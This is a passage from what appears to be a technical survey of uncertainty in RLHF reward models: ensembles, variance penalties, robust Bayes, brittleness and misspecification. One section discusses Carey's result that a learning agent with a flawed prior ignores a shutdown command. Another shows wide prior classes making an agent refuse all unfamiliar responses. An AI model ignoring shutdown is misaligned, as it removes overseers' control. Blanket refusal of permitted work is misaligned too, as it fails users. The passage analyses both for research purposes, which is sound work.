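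*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed weighted average of two objectives, one based on a trusted "nominal" score and the other on the worst case. With a 60:40 split and a nominal score of +1, the response with two low scores would get 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6. The result is never below the lowest score, but it is the same whether one ensemble member gives that score or five do.

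The rules also differ in how they handle the constant that Bradley–Terry data leave undetermined. If each ensemble member adds its own constant to every score, independently of everything else, the exponential formula lowers every response's score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Under worst-case aggregation, however, a member with a very low constant can determine the whole ranking.

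Such shared shifts can be large. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports on ten reward models, trained under identical conditions, that score responses from 1 to 20. The median variance of the preferred response's score ranged from 3.81 to 5.14 across four groups of test prompts. The variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses was smaller, averaging 2.37 for chat and 0.09 for reasoning. If the models' errors on the two responses were independent, the gap would have a larger variance than either score. On reasoning prompts, the models' scores differed in level but hardly at all in the gap.

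### One β for two purposes

In these formulas, β weights the penalty for distorting the reward distribution. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the β that weights the KL penalty on the policy. They do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two have distinct roles.

Tying c to β keeps the penalty, s²/(2β), in proportion to the scores. If an engineer doubles every score and doubles β to match, the penalty also doubles, whereas a separately tuned c would have to be halved. Tying them also makes the system more cautious when the KL penalty is weak, which is when the policy can move furthest from the training data.

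The drawback is that β then controls both how far the policy can move and how heavily uncertainty is penalized. In the earlier example, response A has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while response B has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The Gaussian formula ranks A higher when β is above about 2.8 and B higher below that. At β = 0.1, A's value is −9.25 and B's is 1.40. An engineer who lowers β from 0.5 to 0.1 just to let the policy move further also makes the uncertainty penalty five times as large. The policy also divides rewards by β, so the penalty's effect on its log-probabilities grows 25-fold.

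Hahami and colleagues suggest that the adversary's price could be a multiple of β. This separates the two decisions but brings back a constant to tune, which their derivation does not determine. The constant depends on how far the engineer trusts the reported distribution. If the reported standard deviation is twice what it should be, the variance penalty is four times too large. A freely tuned coefficient may have been correcting for such errors.

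The variance can also enter through the limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) leaves the score unchanged and uses the reward variances to determine this limit. Shifting probability toward an uncertain response counts more against the limit. A response that the starting policy already gives often can keep its probability even if its score is uncertain, whereas a penalty on the score would lower that probability.

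### What a small ensemble can measure

If the scores are Gaussian, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from K members is √(2/(K − 1)). This is 71% for K = 5 and 47% for K = 10, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. If the true variance is 1, the estimate from five members will fall between 0.12 and 2.79 in 95% of cases, and at β = 0.5 the penalty equals this estimate. Heavier tails make the error larger.

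Tuning c helps only with errors that the variance estimates share. If an ensemble usually underestimates variance, a larger c compensates on average. But it doesn't correct for differences in which responses have estimates that are too low by chance, and optimization favors those responses. Suppose 100 responses have equal means and a true variance of 1, and the ensemble has five members whose errors are independent across responses. The smallest of the 100 estimated variances will typically be about 0.06, so the response that looks safest gets almost no penalty.

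Using the exact formula instead of the Gaussian one does not remove the problem. Suppose a team trains five reward models, and 80% of all the models it could have trained would score a response at +1 and the rest at −3. In about a third of cases (0.8⁵ = 0.33), all five score it at +1. The estimated uncertainty is then zero, and the pessimistic value is +1 at every β. Averaged over all possible ensembles of five, the exact formula gives −1.25 at β = 0.5, compared with −2.20 for the full distribution. Hahami and colleagues prove that the bias is always toward too little pessimism.

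They recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, because estimates of κ₃ and κ₄ from five members are even less reliable than estimates of the variance. In this example the Gaussian formula has no such optimistic bias, but its values range from +1 to −6.2 depending on how many of the five members give −3.

### Heavy tails

The exponential average gives extreme weight to low rewards, so it is finite only if the probability of low rewards falls fast enough. For example, a double-exponential distribution has a density proportional to exp(−|r − μ|/b), and its variance is 2 when b = 1. At β = 2, its pessimistic value is 0.58 below the mean, close to the penalty of 0.50 that the Gaussian formula gives. At β = 1.1, the exact penalty is 1.93 and the Gaussian one is 0.91. When β is 1 or less, the exact penalty is infinite.

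Student's t distribution has still heavier tails, and its penalty is infinite at every β. Putting a Gamma distribution on the prior precision λ, an ordinary way to model uncertainty about it, gives Student's t in every direction that the comparisons never vary. Modeling that uncertainty can therefore turn a large penalty into an infinite one. An ensemble drawn from such a distribution would not reveal this, because any finite set of scores gives a finite value. That value depends almost entirely on the lowest score and tends to keep falling as the ensemble grows.

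For such cases, Hahami and colleagues suggest a quantile rule such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the ensemble with two low scores, CVaR is −3 for the worst fifth and −0.6 for the worst half. For a Gaussian with α = 20%, it is μ − 1.4s. CVaR is finite whenever the distribution has a finite mean, but it does not make up for a small ensemble, since the worst fifth of five members is a single score. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR to the worst responses that a policy produces. This protects against bad luck in sampling, but not against errors in the reward model.

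A reward model's errors can also be heavy-tailed across responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if they are, some policies can reach arbitrarily high learned reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. If the tails are light, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful. The reward models measured in the paper were consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about the KL penalty, but it does not establish the shape of the uncertainty about any one response's reward.

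### Noise in the reward itself

In the calculations so far, p has described uncertainty about a fixed reward. Some reward models instead treat the reward itself as noisy and predict a Gaussian mean and standard deviation for each response. Subtracting this aleatoric variance makes a system avoid responses that people disagree about. Developers might want that, but it differs from avoiding responses whose reward is poorly known.

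Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained a model of this kind on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, and they used disagreement among three such models as a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty. They found that what the predicted variance means depends on the training loss. Suppose half the annotators rate a response 2 and half rate it 4. Maximum likelihood, which makes the observed ratings as probable as possible, gives a standard deviation of 1. The other loss they tested draws a random score from the predicted Gaussian and penalizes its squared distance from the rating R. On average this equals

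(μ − R)² + s²

which is smallest when s = 0, no matter how much annotators disagree. In their training runs, s shrank to roughly 0.01. The models trained this way nevertheless ranked responses more accurately than those trained by maximum likelihood, scoring 92.9 against 91.7 on the RewardBench test with one base model and 89.9 against 87.6 with another. A team that chose its loss by accuracy alone would choose the one that erases the variance.

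Yan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, use a similar squared-error loss and derive the same shrinkage. They interpret a small s as a sign that the model is confident and take their nominal score from the head with the smallest s. Under this interpretation, s reflects how far training has reduced it for similar inputs, so it measures familiarity more than disagreement among annotators. Maximum likelihood does not separate familiarity from disagreement either. Lou and colleagues' model predicted much larger variances for multiplication problems than for familiar prompts, although people have little reason to disagree about the product of two numbers.

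A noisy reward is harder to learn from pairwise comparisons than from ratings. *RewardUQ* explains that adding Gaussian noise to the rewards flattens the logistic curve and moves every predicted probability toward 50%. For example, a 73% preference could come from a gap of 1 between two noiseless rewards or from a gap of 2 between rewards that each have a noise variance of 4.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a stronger result for a model in which all the randomness in people's choices comes from the Gaussian rewards. The probability that A beats B is then

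Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by 10 leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the scale. But the scale matters for a variance penalty. At β = 4, responses A and B from the earlier example have pessimistic values of about 1.7 and 1.6, so the system picks A. After multiplication by 10, the values are −8.1 and 15.5, and it picks B. A penalty of k standard deviations would preserve the order, because it grows in proportion to the means.

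Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1 and the response exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, the mean must be 1 and the standard deviation about 1. In their experiments on real preference data, however, the labels came from another reward model or a language model judge, with thresholds set at quantiles of its scores. The scale of the variance, and therefore the size of the penalty, then depends on the external scorer and the chosen quantiles.

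## Theorems on sets of priors and the weight given to the truth

Robust Bayes replaces a single prior with a set of plausible priors and reports the range of conclusions they lead to. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, trace the idea to work that the statisticians Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good published in 1952. They quote James Berger, who wrote in 1984 that nobody can state a prior without error, especially in a limited time. For example, an engineer who puts the probability that some kind of response is harmful at 1% could hardly defend that figure against 0.5% or 3%.

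### Ranges over a class of priors

The best-known class is ε-contamination:

π = (1 − ε)·π₀ + ε·q

Here π₀ is the base prior, ε is the share of it that the analyst distrusts, and q can be any distribution in a chosen set. Suppose π₀ gives a 1% probability that a kind of response is harmful, ε is 0.1 and q is unrestricted. The prior probability of harm then ranges from 0.9 × 1% = 0.9%, when q puts all its weight on "harmless", to 0.9% + 10% = 10.9%, when q puts all its weight on "harmful". Updating both ends of this range by Bayes' rule gives the posterior range. In the table, evidence of 100 to 1 against harm means that the observed data are 100 times as probable if the response is harmless as they are if it is harmful.

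| Evidence | Lowest | Base prior | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant data | 0.9% | 1% | 10.9% |
| 100 to 1 against harm | 0.009% | 0.010% | 0.12% |
| 100 to 1 for harm | 48% | 50% | 92% |
| 10,000 to 1 for harm | 98.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The range measures how far the data have settled the question. If an engineer collects 60,000 comparisons and none bears on this kind of response, the first row still applies. Evidence can also widen the range, as in the third row, when it is strong enough to cast doubt on the base prior but too weak to settle the question.

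A wide range need not affect the decision. Suppose the response is worth +1 if harmless and −20 if harmful, and refusing is worth 0. Responding is better whenever the probability of harm is below 1/21, about 4.8%. With no data, the range includes 4.8%, so the choice depends on the prior. In each of the other rows, every prior in the class leads to the same choice.

For the general case, Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, use formulas that Peter Huber published in 1973. If the base prior gives an event the posterior probability P, then

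highest = (P + e·r) / (1 + e·r)

lowest = P / (1 + e·r′)

where e = ε/(1 − ε). The number r is the largest likelihood that any parameter value inside the event gives the data, divided by the average likelihood under the base prior. The number r′ is the same ratio for values outside the event.

These formulas can be applied to the earlier example, in which annotators preferred the response with one more source in all ten comparisons. With ε = 0.1, the highest posterior probability that annotators dislike sources (θ < 0) is 0.6% for a base prior with λ = 1 and 0.03% for λ = 0.01. The direction of the preference is therefore secure, but its strength is still uncertain. The probability that θ exceeds 10, which would mean each additional source multiplies the odds of winning by more than 22,000, ranges from 32% to 54% when λ = 0.01 and from nearly 0 to 79% when λ = 1.

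The narrower prior gives the wider range because the ten unanimous choices have a low average likelihood under it, which makes r large. Al-Labadi and Evans call this prior–data conflict, meaning that the true value lies in the tails of the prior. They show that the inferences they study are robust when there is no such conflict but may not be otherwise. An engineer can check for conflict before computing any range, though only in directions that the data cover.

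The formulas bound probabilities, but a conservative reward model needs a bound on expected reward, which unrestricted contamination does not provide. With ε = 0.1 and no data in some direction, q could put all its weight on θ = −1,000 and bring the posterior mean to −100. The analyst has to limit the size of the reward or restrict q. Watson and Holmes note that statisticians usually restrict q, for instance to distributions with a single peak.

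### Small changes to the prior

The ranges above are global measures of robustness, because they cover every prior in the class. Local measures use derivatives to find how fast a conclusion changes as ε increases from zero. They take less computation, but they can mislead when ε is not tiny. In the harm example with evidence 100 to 1 for harm, the posterior probability starts at 50% and initially rises by 25 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in ε. Extrapolating at that rate to ε = 0.1 would give a probability of 300%, while the true maximum is 92%. With evidence 100 to 1 against harm, extrapolation gives 0.11%, close to the true maximum of 0.12%.

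A local measure of sensitivity also depends on how the analyst mixes the original prior π₀ with an alternative q. *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang, 2019) compares ε-contamination with geometric mixing, in which the new prior is proportional to π₀^(1−ε)·q^ε. It measures sensitivity by the curvature, at ε = 0, of the divergence between the original and new posteriors. For KL divergence, this curvature is the posterior variance of q/π₀ under contamination and of log(q/π₀) under geometric mixing.

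One example is a coin tossed 20 times. When the base prior is uniform and q is a more concentrated prior with the same mean, the two curvature measures are 0.21 and 0.10. When the base prior instead expects 25% heads and q is again a more concentrated version of it, they are 0.33 and 3.01. Changing the pair of priors therefore raises the first measure by about half and multiplies the second by 31.

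For reward models, changing λ amounts to mixing priors geometrically. A geometric mixture of two zero-mean Gaussians is another zero-mean Gaussian, whose precision is the weighted average of theirs. Power-scaling is also a form of geometric mixing. Neither method can be used to study what would happen if the prior had a second peak, because all the priors they produce have the same basic shape.

### Decisions against the worst nearby distribution

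In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald published a theory of decisions based on the minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. Watson and Holmes object that this rule is always extremely pessimistic and ignores the evidence about which outcomes are plausible. They prefer a rule developed by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, in which the analyst considers only distributions within a KL divergence C of the fitted posterior. For each action, the analyst finds the distribution in this "ball" with the highest expected loss, then picks the action for which that loss is smallest.

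The worst distribution comes from the same exponential reweighting that produces the pessimistic value of a reward, and the reweighting gets stronger as C grows. One reason Watson and Holmes give for using KL divergence is that, among a broad family of divergences, it is the only one that gives the same worst distribution whether you update on the data in two batches or all at once.

In the harm example, an adversary has to raise the probability of harm from 1% to 4.8% to make refusing the better choice, which takes a divergence of 0.037. After evidence of 100 to 1 against harm, the required divergence rises to 0.25. This required divergence is the critical radius, and an engineer can report it without first choosing C.

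A ball with a fixed radius does not shrink as data arrive. Raising the probability of harm from 1% to 10.9% takes a divergence of 0.17, so at first a ball of that radius has the same upper end as the contamination class. After the 100-to-1 evidence, the ball still allows 3.4%, while the contamination class allows 0.12%. The contamination class allows for error only in the prior, whereas the ball allows for error in the finished posterior, including error from the likelihood or an approximation, so more data do not automatically reduce that allowance.

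No distribution in the ball gives any probability to a hypothesis that the posterior has ruled out, because that would make the divergence infinite. For an ensemble of five equally weighted reward models, the adversary can only reweight the five. The divergence can reach at most log 5, or about 1.6, when the adversary puts all the weight on the model with the lowest score. Watson and Holmes suggest examining such weights when choosing the radius C, and treating C as too large if nearly all the weight falls on a few extreme samples.

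### Brittleness and stability

So far, moderate changes to the prior have had moderate effects wherever there was enough data. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, start with an example of this. A bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads, so the probability that it is the unfair coin is 0.91. Miscounting the coins by two, or being wrong by a percentage point about the fair coins' chance of heads, hardly changes this probability.

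The same three mathematicians prove that this robustness can disappear when observations are real numbers recorded to high precision. Their first result, in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2018), concerns a quantity X between 0 and 1 whose distribution is unknown. The analyst wants to estimate the mean of X and specifies a prior only for the first k moments (the averages of X, X² and so on up to Xᵏ). As the precision of the data increases, the posterior estimates of the mean across all priors that fit this specification come to range from 0 to 1, however large k is and however many observations there are.

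The second result starts from a complete model and lets each distribution in it move by a small distance α. The distance is the Prokhorov metric, under which two distributions are close if neither gives any set much more probability than the other gives a slightly enlarged version of that set. If the data are precise enough relative to α, the posterior estimate can reach either end of the range of values that the original prior considered possible. This holds for any α above zero and any number of observations. Under extra conditions, it also holds for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

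Owhadi and colleagues show the mechanism with a single observation at 0.5. In model a, a parameter θ between 0 and 1 sets whether the distribution concentrates near 0 or near 1, and the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. Model b is nearly identical, except that for every θ below 0.999 the density in a very narrow gap around 0.5 is a billion times lower. The gap is so narrow that the two models are almost equally far from any other distribution. But the observation falls inside the gap, so nearly all the posterior probability moves to θ above 0.999, and the estimated mean is close to 1.

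One objection is that nobody would choose model b before seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst-case priors always depend on the data in this kind of analysis, so rejecting them for this would mean rejecting robust Bayes altogether. They also test a restriction that excludes extreme gaps. In one example, every candidate distribution must give each observation a probability within a factor γ of a reference value. The highest possible posterior probability of the event they study is then 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)) after n observations. It is 0.5 if γ = 1, but then nothing can be learned from the data, because every candidate predicts them equally well. With γ = 1.1, it is 0.87 after 10 observations and 0.9999 after 50. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict. A related paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), remarks that the problem does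 not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods.

Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves what looks like the opposite. If two priors differ by a total variation distance of D, their posteriors on the same data differ by at most

2D / Z

where Z is the average likelihood under the original prior, scaled so that the likelihood never exceeds 1. A similar bound holds for changes to the likelihood.

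Both results are correct, and they are compatible because they measure closeness differently. Owhadi and colleagues call two models close if, at each parameter value, they give similar distributions over all possible data. Two such models can still differ greatly at the one data point that was observed. Sprungk keeps the observed data fixed and averages the difference in log-likelihood over the prior. Under this measure, models a and b are far apart, because their log-likelihoods at 0.5 differ by 20.7 for nearly every θ. Priors that share k moments can also be far apart in total variation, so the stability bound does not limit how much their posteriors differ.

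The stability bound is often too weak to be useful. With evidence 100 to 1 for harm, Z is 0.02, and the bound on the effect of 10% contamination is about 10, although no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. For a linear reward head with 100 directions in which the data contribute 100 to the curvature and λ = 0.1, Z is at most about 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Sprungk explains that sensitivity really does grow as data accumulate, because the posterior concentrates on a small region around the truth, and a tiny change to the prior can remove all the probability from that region. Contamination cannot do this because it keeps a share 1 − ε of the original prior.

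The brittleness theorem does not apply directly to pairwise comparisons, because it requires the probability of any sufficiently precise observation to be close to zero under every model, and a choice between two responses has only two outcomes. It could apply to reward models trained on finely graded numerical ratings. Comparisons have a milder form of the problem, because small errors in the likelihood multiply. Suppose two reward functions both give the observed choice a 50% probability in each of 1,000 comparisons, but each probability could be off by one percentage point. If all the errors favored the first function, each comparison would favor it by 0.51 to 0.49, and together they would favor it by about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Independent errors would largely cancel, so the danger comes from a model of human choice that is systematically wrong.

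### Guarantees that depend on the weight of the truth

Several proposals for cautious agents use the spread of a posterior to avoid harm, and each needs the prior to give some weight to the right hypothesis. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues, treats a reward function written by a designer as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer wrote it with certain training environments in mind, so the agent assumes only that it leads to good behavior there. If w is a candidate for the true reward weights and φ is the average of the features that the written reward produces in training, then

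posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(β·wᵀφ) / Z(w)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards and Z(w) normalizes over the rewards the designer could have written. The agent draws a sample of weights from this posterior and picks the plan whose worst reward across the sample is highest.

In the paper's main example, a robot meets lava after deployment but never saw it in training. The lava entry of φ is zero for every reward the designer could have written, so the likelihood does not depend on the weight of lava. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior, as in the unseen directions of a linear reward head. The robot avoids lava only if some sampled weight makes lava bad enough. With a prior that gives 1% to "lava is disastrous", 50 samples would miss that hypothesis 60% of the time. The number of samples therefore affects how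 cautious the robot is, much as k does in a lower bound.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) removes the dependence on sampling. Its idealized agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β, here a number just below 1. It then either follows the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models or defers to a human mentor.

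The truth stays among those models if its posterior probability stays above 1 − β. Let v be the posterior probability of the true model. When a new observation arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies v by the probability that the true model gave the observation, divided by the average probability that all the models gave it. If the data come from the true model, the expected value of 1/v therefore never increases. A standard inequality for such sequences implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below

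δ × prior probability of the truth

If the truth has a prior probability of 1% and δ is 5%, the floor is 0.05%, so β must be above 0.9995. In the harm example, evidence of 100 to 1 against harm reduced the probability of harm by a factor of 99. If the response really is harmful, there is at most a 1% chance that evidence this misleading will ever appear.

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee against causing unprecedented events also relies on another model, which matches the true one until the event happens and predicts the minimum reward from then on. Until the event happens, both models fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays the same as the ratio of their priors. No amount of experience without the event can therefore make the agent less cautious about it, provided that the prior includes the pessimistic model and β is high enough to keep it.

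*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, applies the same floor to a guardrail that checks each proposed action. For every hypothesis, the guardrail multiplies the posterior probability by the probability of harm under that hypothesis. Let M be the largest of these products. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

probability of harm under the true hypothesis ≤ M / (δ × prior probability of the truth)

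If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 1% and δ = 5%, the bound is 2,000 times M. With these values, when a hypothesis on which the action is certainly harmful has a posterior probability of 0.01%, the guarantee is only that the risk is at most 20%. Computing the bound also requires the prior probability of the true hypothesis, which is unknown because nobody knows which hypothesis is true. For independent, identically distributed data, the paper proves that the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis eventually gives a valid bound without this factor, but it gives the engineer no way to tell when this has happened.

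These theorems assume a finite or countable list of hypotheses. Under a Gaussian prior on the weights of a reward head, every setting of the weights has probability zero, so the bounds are vacuous. Rounding the weights does not help much, because a uniform prior over all settings of 4,096 weights stored at 16 bits gives each setting a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹⁷²⁸.

The guarantees no longer hold if the prior gives the truth zero probability. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) examines this problem in an agent that learns a person's reward function and treats a shutdown command as evidence about it. The agent has a reason to obey as long as it can conclude from the command that continuing would be bad. Carey constructs cases in which the agent ignores the command because a programmer made an error in the set of possible reward functions.

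Suppose a person is 100 times as likely to order a shutdown if the agent's action is harmful than if it is harmless. The order raises a 1% prior probability of harm to about 50%, but a prior of 0 stays at 0 however often the person repeats the order. Carey argues for designs in which obeying a shutdown command depends on one small, verified component rather than on the whole prior being right. Contamination with an unrestricted q partly fixes the zero-prior problem by giving weight to hypotheses the base prior left out, but only those that someone has written down.

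### Whether wide classes make an agent useless

Widening the class of priors protects against more errors, but it can also leave an agent unable to act. In the harm example, ε = 0.1 lets the probability of harm reach 10% even if the base prior puts it at zero. The worst-case value of responding is then 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the agent refuses every kind of response on which it has no data, whatever the engineer knew about those responses beforehand. With a base prior of 1%, the agent would respond only if ε were below 0.038.

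One reply is that a little relevant evidence is often enough to settle the choice. With ε = 0.1 and a base prior of 1%, a likelihood ratio of 2.5 to 1 against harm makes responding the better choice under every prior in the class. If the loss from a harmful response were 1,000 instead of 20, the agent would need a ratio of about 120 to 1, which seems reasonable when the stakes are higher. This reply works for contamination because the class keeps the likelihood fixed, but it fails for the classes in the brittleness theorems, whose ranges stay wide however much data the analyst collects.

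Cohen and Hutter respond by letting the agent ask a mentor for help. They prove that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. The result again requires the truth to have positive prior probability, and it is asymptotic. Before then, raising β to protect against a smaller prior probability of the truth makes the agent keep more models, so it may defer more often and take up more of the mentor's time.

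## Theorems and simulations with a wrong model of human choice

Most of the calculations so far varied the prior and assumed that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. If people choose differently, the posterior can have too much or too little uncertainty for the number of comparisons. It can also concentrate on the wrong reward, in which case correcting the uncertainty only gives a more accurate measure of how well the data determine that wrong reward.

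### Where the posterior settles

Suppose annotators value each source in a response at 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they would pick a response with one more source 80% of the time and one with three more 98% of the time. But these annotators notice only which list of sources is longer, and they pick the longer list 80% of the time in both cases. An engineer who assumes Bradley–Terry and fits a single reward per source, θ, cannot match the 80% rate in both cases.

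As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the value θ* whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones in KL divergence. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews the conditions for this, which include a single closest value and a prior that gives some probability to its neighborhood. The closest value also gives the real choices the highest average log-probability, so ordinary training without a prior approaches it too. In this example, θ* solves

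average of (p − σ(θd))·d = 0

where d is the difference in the number of sources and p is the actual probability that an annotator picks the longer list. The solution depends on which comparisons the engineer collects. The table gives it for three datasets of 10,000 comparisons.

| Comparisons that differ by three sources (the rest differ by one) | Fitted reward per source | Posterior standard deviation |
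|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.022 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 0.48 | 0.009 |

Three teams could question the same annotators and get these three answers, each with a small reported uncertainty. The true value, 1.39, is 14 to 103 standard deviations above each answer. In the middle row, a conservative system with k = 2 subtracts 0.02 from an estimate that is wrong by 0.80. The estimate's dependence on the mix of comparisons is one form of the distribution shift that Ackermann and colleagues describe.

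### The width of the posterior

Two matrices determine the width. V is the average curvature of the loss per comparison, and D is the average squared slope. Let d now be the features of response A minus those of response B, let y be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 otherwise, and let σ be the predicted probability of A at θ*. Then

V = average of σ(1 − σ)·d·dᵀ

D = average of (y − σ)²·d·dᵀ

With n comparisons, nV is approximately the data's part of the matrix H in the Laplace approximation.

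The statisticians Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart proved that, under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian with covariance V⁻¹/n even if the model is wrong. But if an engineer collected many datasets of the same size and fitted the model to each, the estimates would scatter around θ* with covariance

V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n

Statisticians call this the sandwich. If the model is right, the average of (y − σ)² is σ(1 − σ), so D equals V and the sandwich reduces to V⁻¹/n. The posterior from a wrong model can be narrower or wider than the sandwich.

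Suppose a processing error records every comparison four times and the model treats the copies as independent. Each real comparison then contributes 4 times the curvature and 16 times the squared slope. The posterior variance falls to a quarter, while the sandwich variance is multiplied by 16/(4 × 4) = 1 and so is unchanged. The reported standard deviation is therefore half what it should be. For 100 near-ties between responses one unit apart, it is 0.1 instead of 0.2. A nominal 95% interval contains θ* in only 67% of datasets, and a lower bound with k = 2 gives the protection expected from k = 1.

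Real preference data can contain less obvious copies. An annotator who ranks four responses supplies six pairwise comparisons, but three of them (first over second, second over third and third over fourth) already imply the other three. Annotators also have habits, which can make their errors correlated. If each annotator labels 100 comparisons of the same kind and the errors in any two of those labels have a correlation of 0.03, the sampling variance is multiplied by 1 + 99 × 0.03, or about 4, which is as bad as counting every comparison four times.

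One repair, called tempering, is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1. Where the data outweigh the prior, this multiplies the posterior's standard deviations by 1/√η. Setting η = 1/4 exactly reverses the effect of counting the same evidence four times. But a single η widens the posterior by the same factor in all those directions, and some features may have more duplicated evidence than others.

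Bagging can correct each direction separately. The analyst draws many resamples of the data, computes a posterior for each and averages the posteriors. Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, cite a theorem by Jonathan Huggins and Jeffrey Miller that gives the covariance of the result as

(V⁻¹ + V⁻¹DV⁻¹) / (cn)

where c is the size of each resample divided by the size of the dataset. If the model is right, c = 1 doubles the variance and c = 2 gives the correct value. With quadruple counting and c = 1, the standard deviation is 1.12 times the correct one, provided that the analyst resamples each comparison together with its copies. If the analyst resamples the rows individually, it is only 0.71 times the correct one, because the resampling again treats the copies as independent. Bagging therefore requires the analyst to know which observations belong together.

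Computing a full posterior for every resample is slow, so Fan and colleagues use a fast approximation that treats all parameters as independent. They prove that bagging restores the correlations this approximation leaves out. For correctly specified models, they recommend halving the bagged variances when c = 1, but halving gives the exact variances only if the parameters are uncorrelated. For example, if there are two parameters and V has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, the correct variance of each parameter is 5.3/n, but the halved value is 3.1/n.

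None of these repairs changes where the distribution is centered. In the middle row of the table, the sandwich formula raises the standard deviation from 0.0121 to 0.0133, and the true reward is still 60 standard deviations from the center. The theorems also require V to be invertible, so they do not cover directions along which the comparisons never vary.

### When more data help slowly or not at all

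A posterior can also concentrate on one hypothesis when that hypothesis is no closer to the truth than the alternative. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which the model contains two coins, with 20% and 80% chances of heads, but the real coin is fair. Both hypotheses are equally wrong, yet each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. An imbalance at least this large, in either direction, occurs in 37% of runs of 100 tosses.

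In this case the analyst can solve the problem by allowing every chance of heads between 20% and 80%. Grünwald and van Ommen show that filling such gaps is not enough in larger models. In their main experiment, the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of four inputs, plus noise. The Bayesian analysis averaged over linear models that used the first 0, 1, 2, and up to 50 inputs. All the models assumed the same amount of noise at every data point. This was false, because half the data points were "easy", with every input and the outcome exactly zero.

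Although these easy points lay exactly on the correct line, they raised the squared prediction error to roughly three times the best achievable for samples of up to about 100 data points. The posterior favored models with far too many inputs and overstated its own accuracy. The same method worked very well when the noise really was equal everywhere. More data eventually fixed the problem, though it took more with 100 inputs than with 50. The results suggest, but do not prove, that the method would never recover with unlimited inputs.

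This happens because Bayesian updating favors whatever gives the observed data a high probability on average over the posterior. No single model in the experiment can have low noise at zero and high noise elsewhere, but a mixture of complicated models can imitate this because their predictions match at zero and differ elsewhere. The mixture therefore predicts the probabilities of outcomes well, even though the individual models and their average prediction are poor.

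Grünwald and van Ommen propose a repair called SafeBayes, which uses the data to choose η. For each candidate value from 1 down to 1/256, the algorithm goes through the data in order and computes the tempered posterior from the earlier points before each new one. It adds up the average loss that individual models drawn from this posterior incur on each new point, then selects the η with the smallest total. Because it scores the models separately, a mixture of bad models doesn't score well just because their combined predictions are good. With half the data uninformative, SafeBayes needed about twice as many points as it did when the model was right, which is about what one would expect of a good method.

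Maximizing marginal likelihood and cross-validating with a logarithmic score, both standard ways to choose the prior precision λ for a reward model, failed as ways to choose η in these experiments. Cross-validation with squared error worked. Grünwald and van Ommen say that they chose a difficult setting on purpose and that whether the problem arises in real data needs further study. Preference data do mix obvious comparisons with hard ones. Peter Grünwald and John Langford had also proved a similar failure earlier, for an artificial classification problem. These results don't establish how often a reward model would have this problem.

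### Errors that leave the ranking intact

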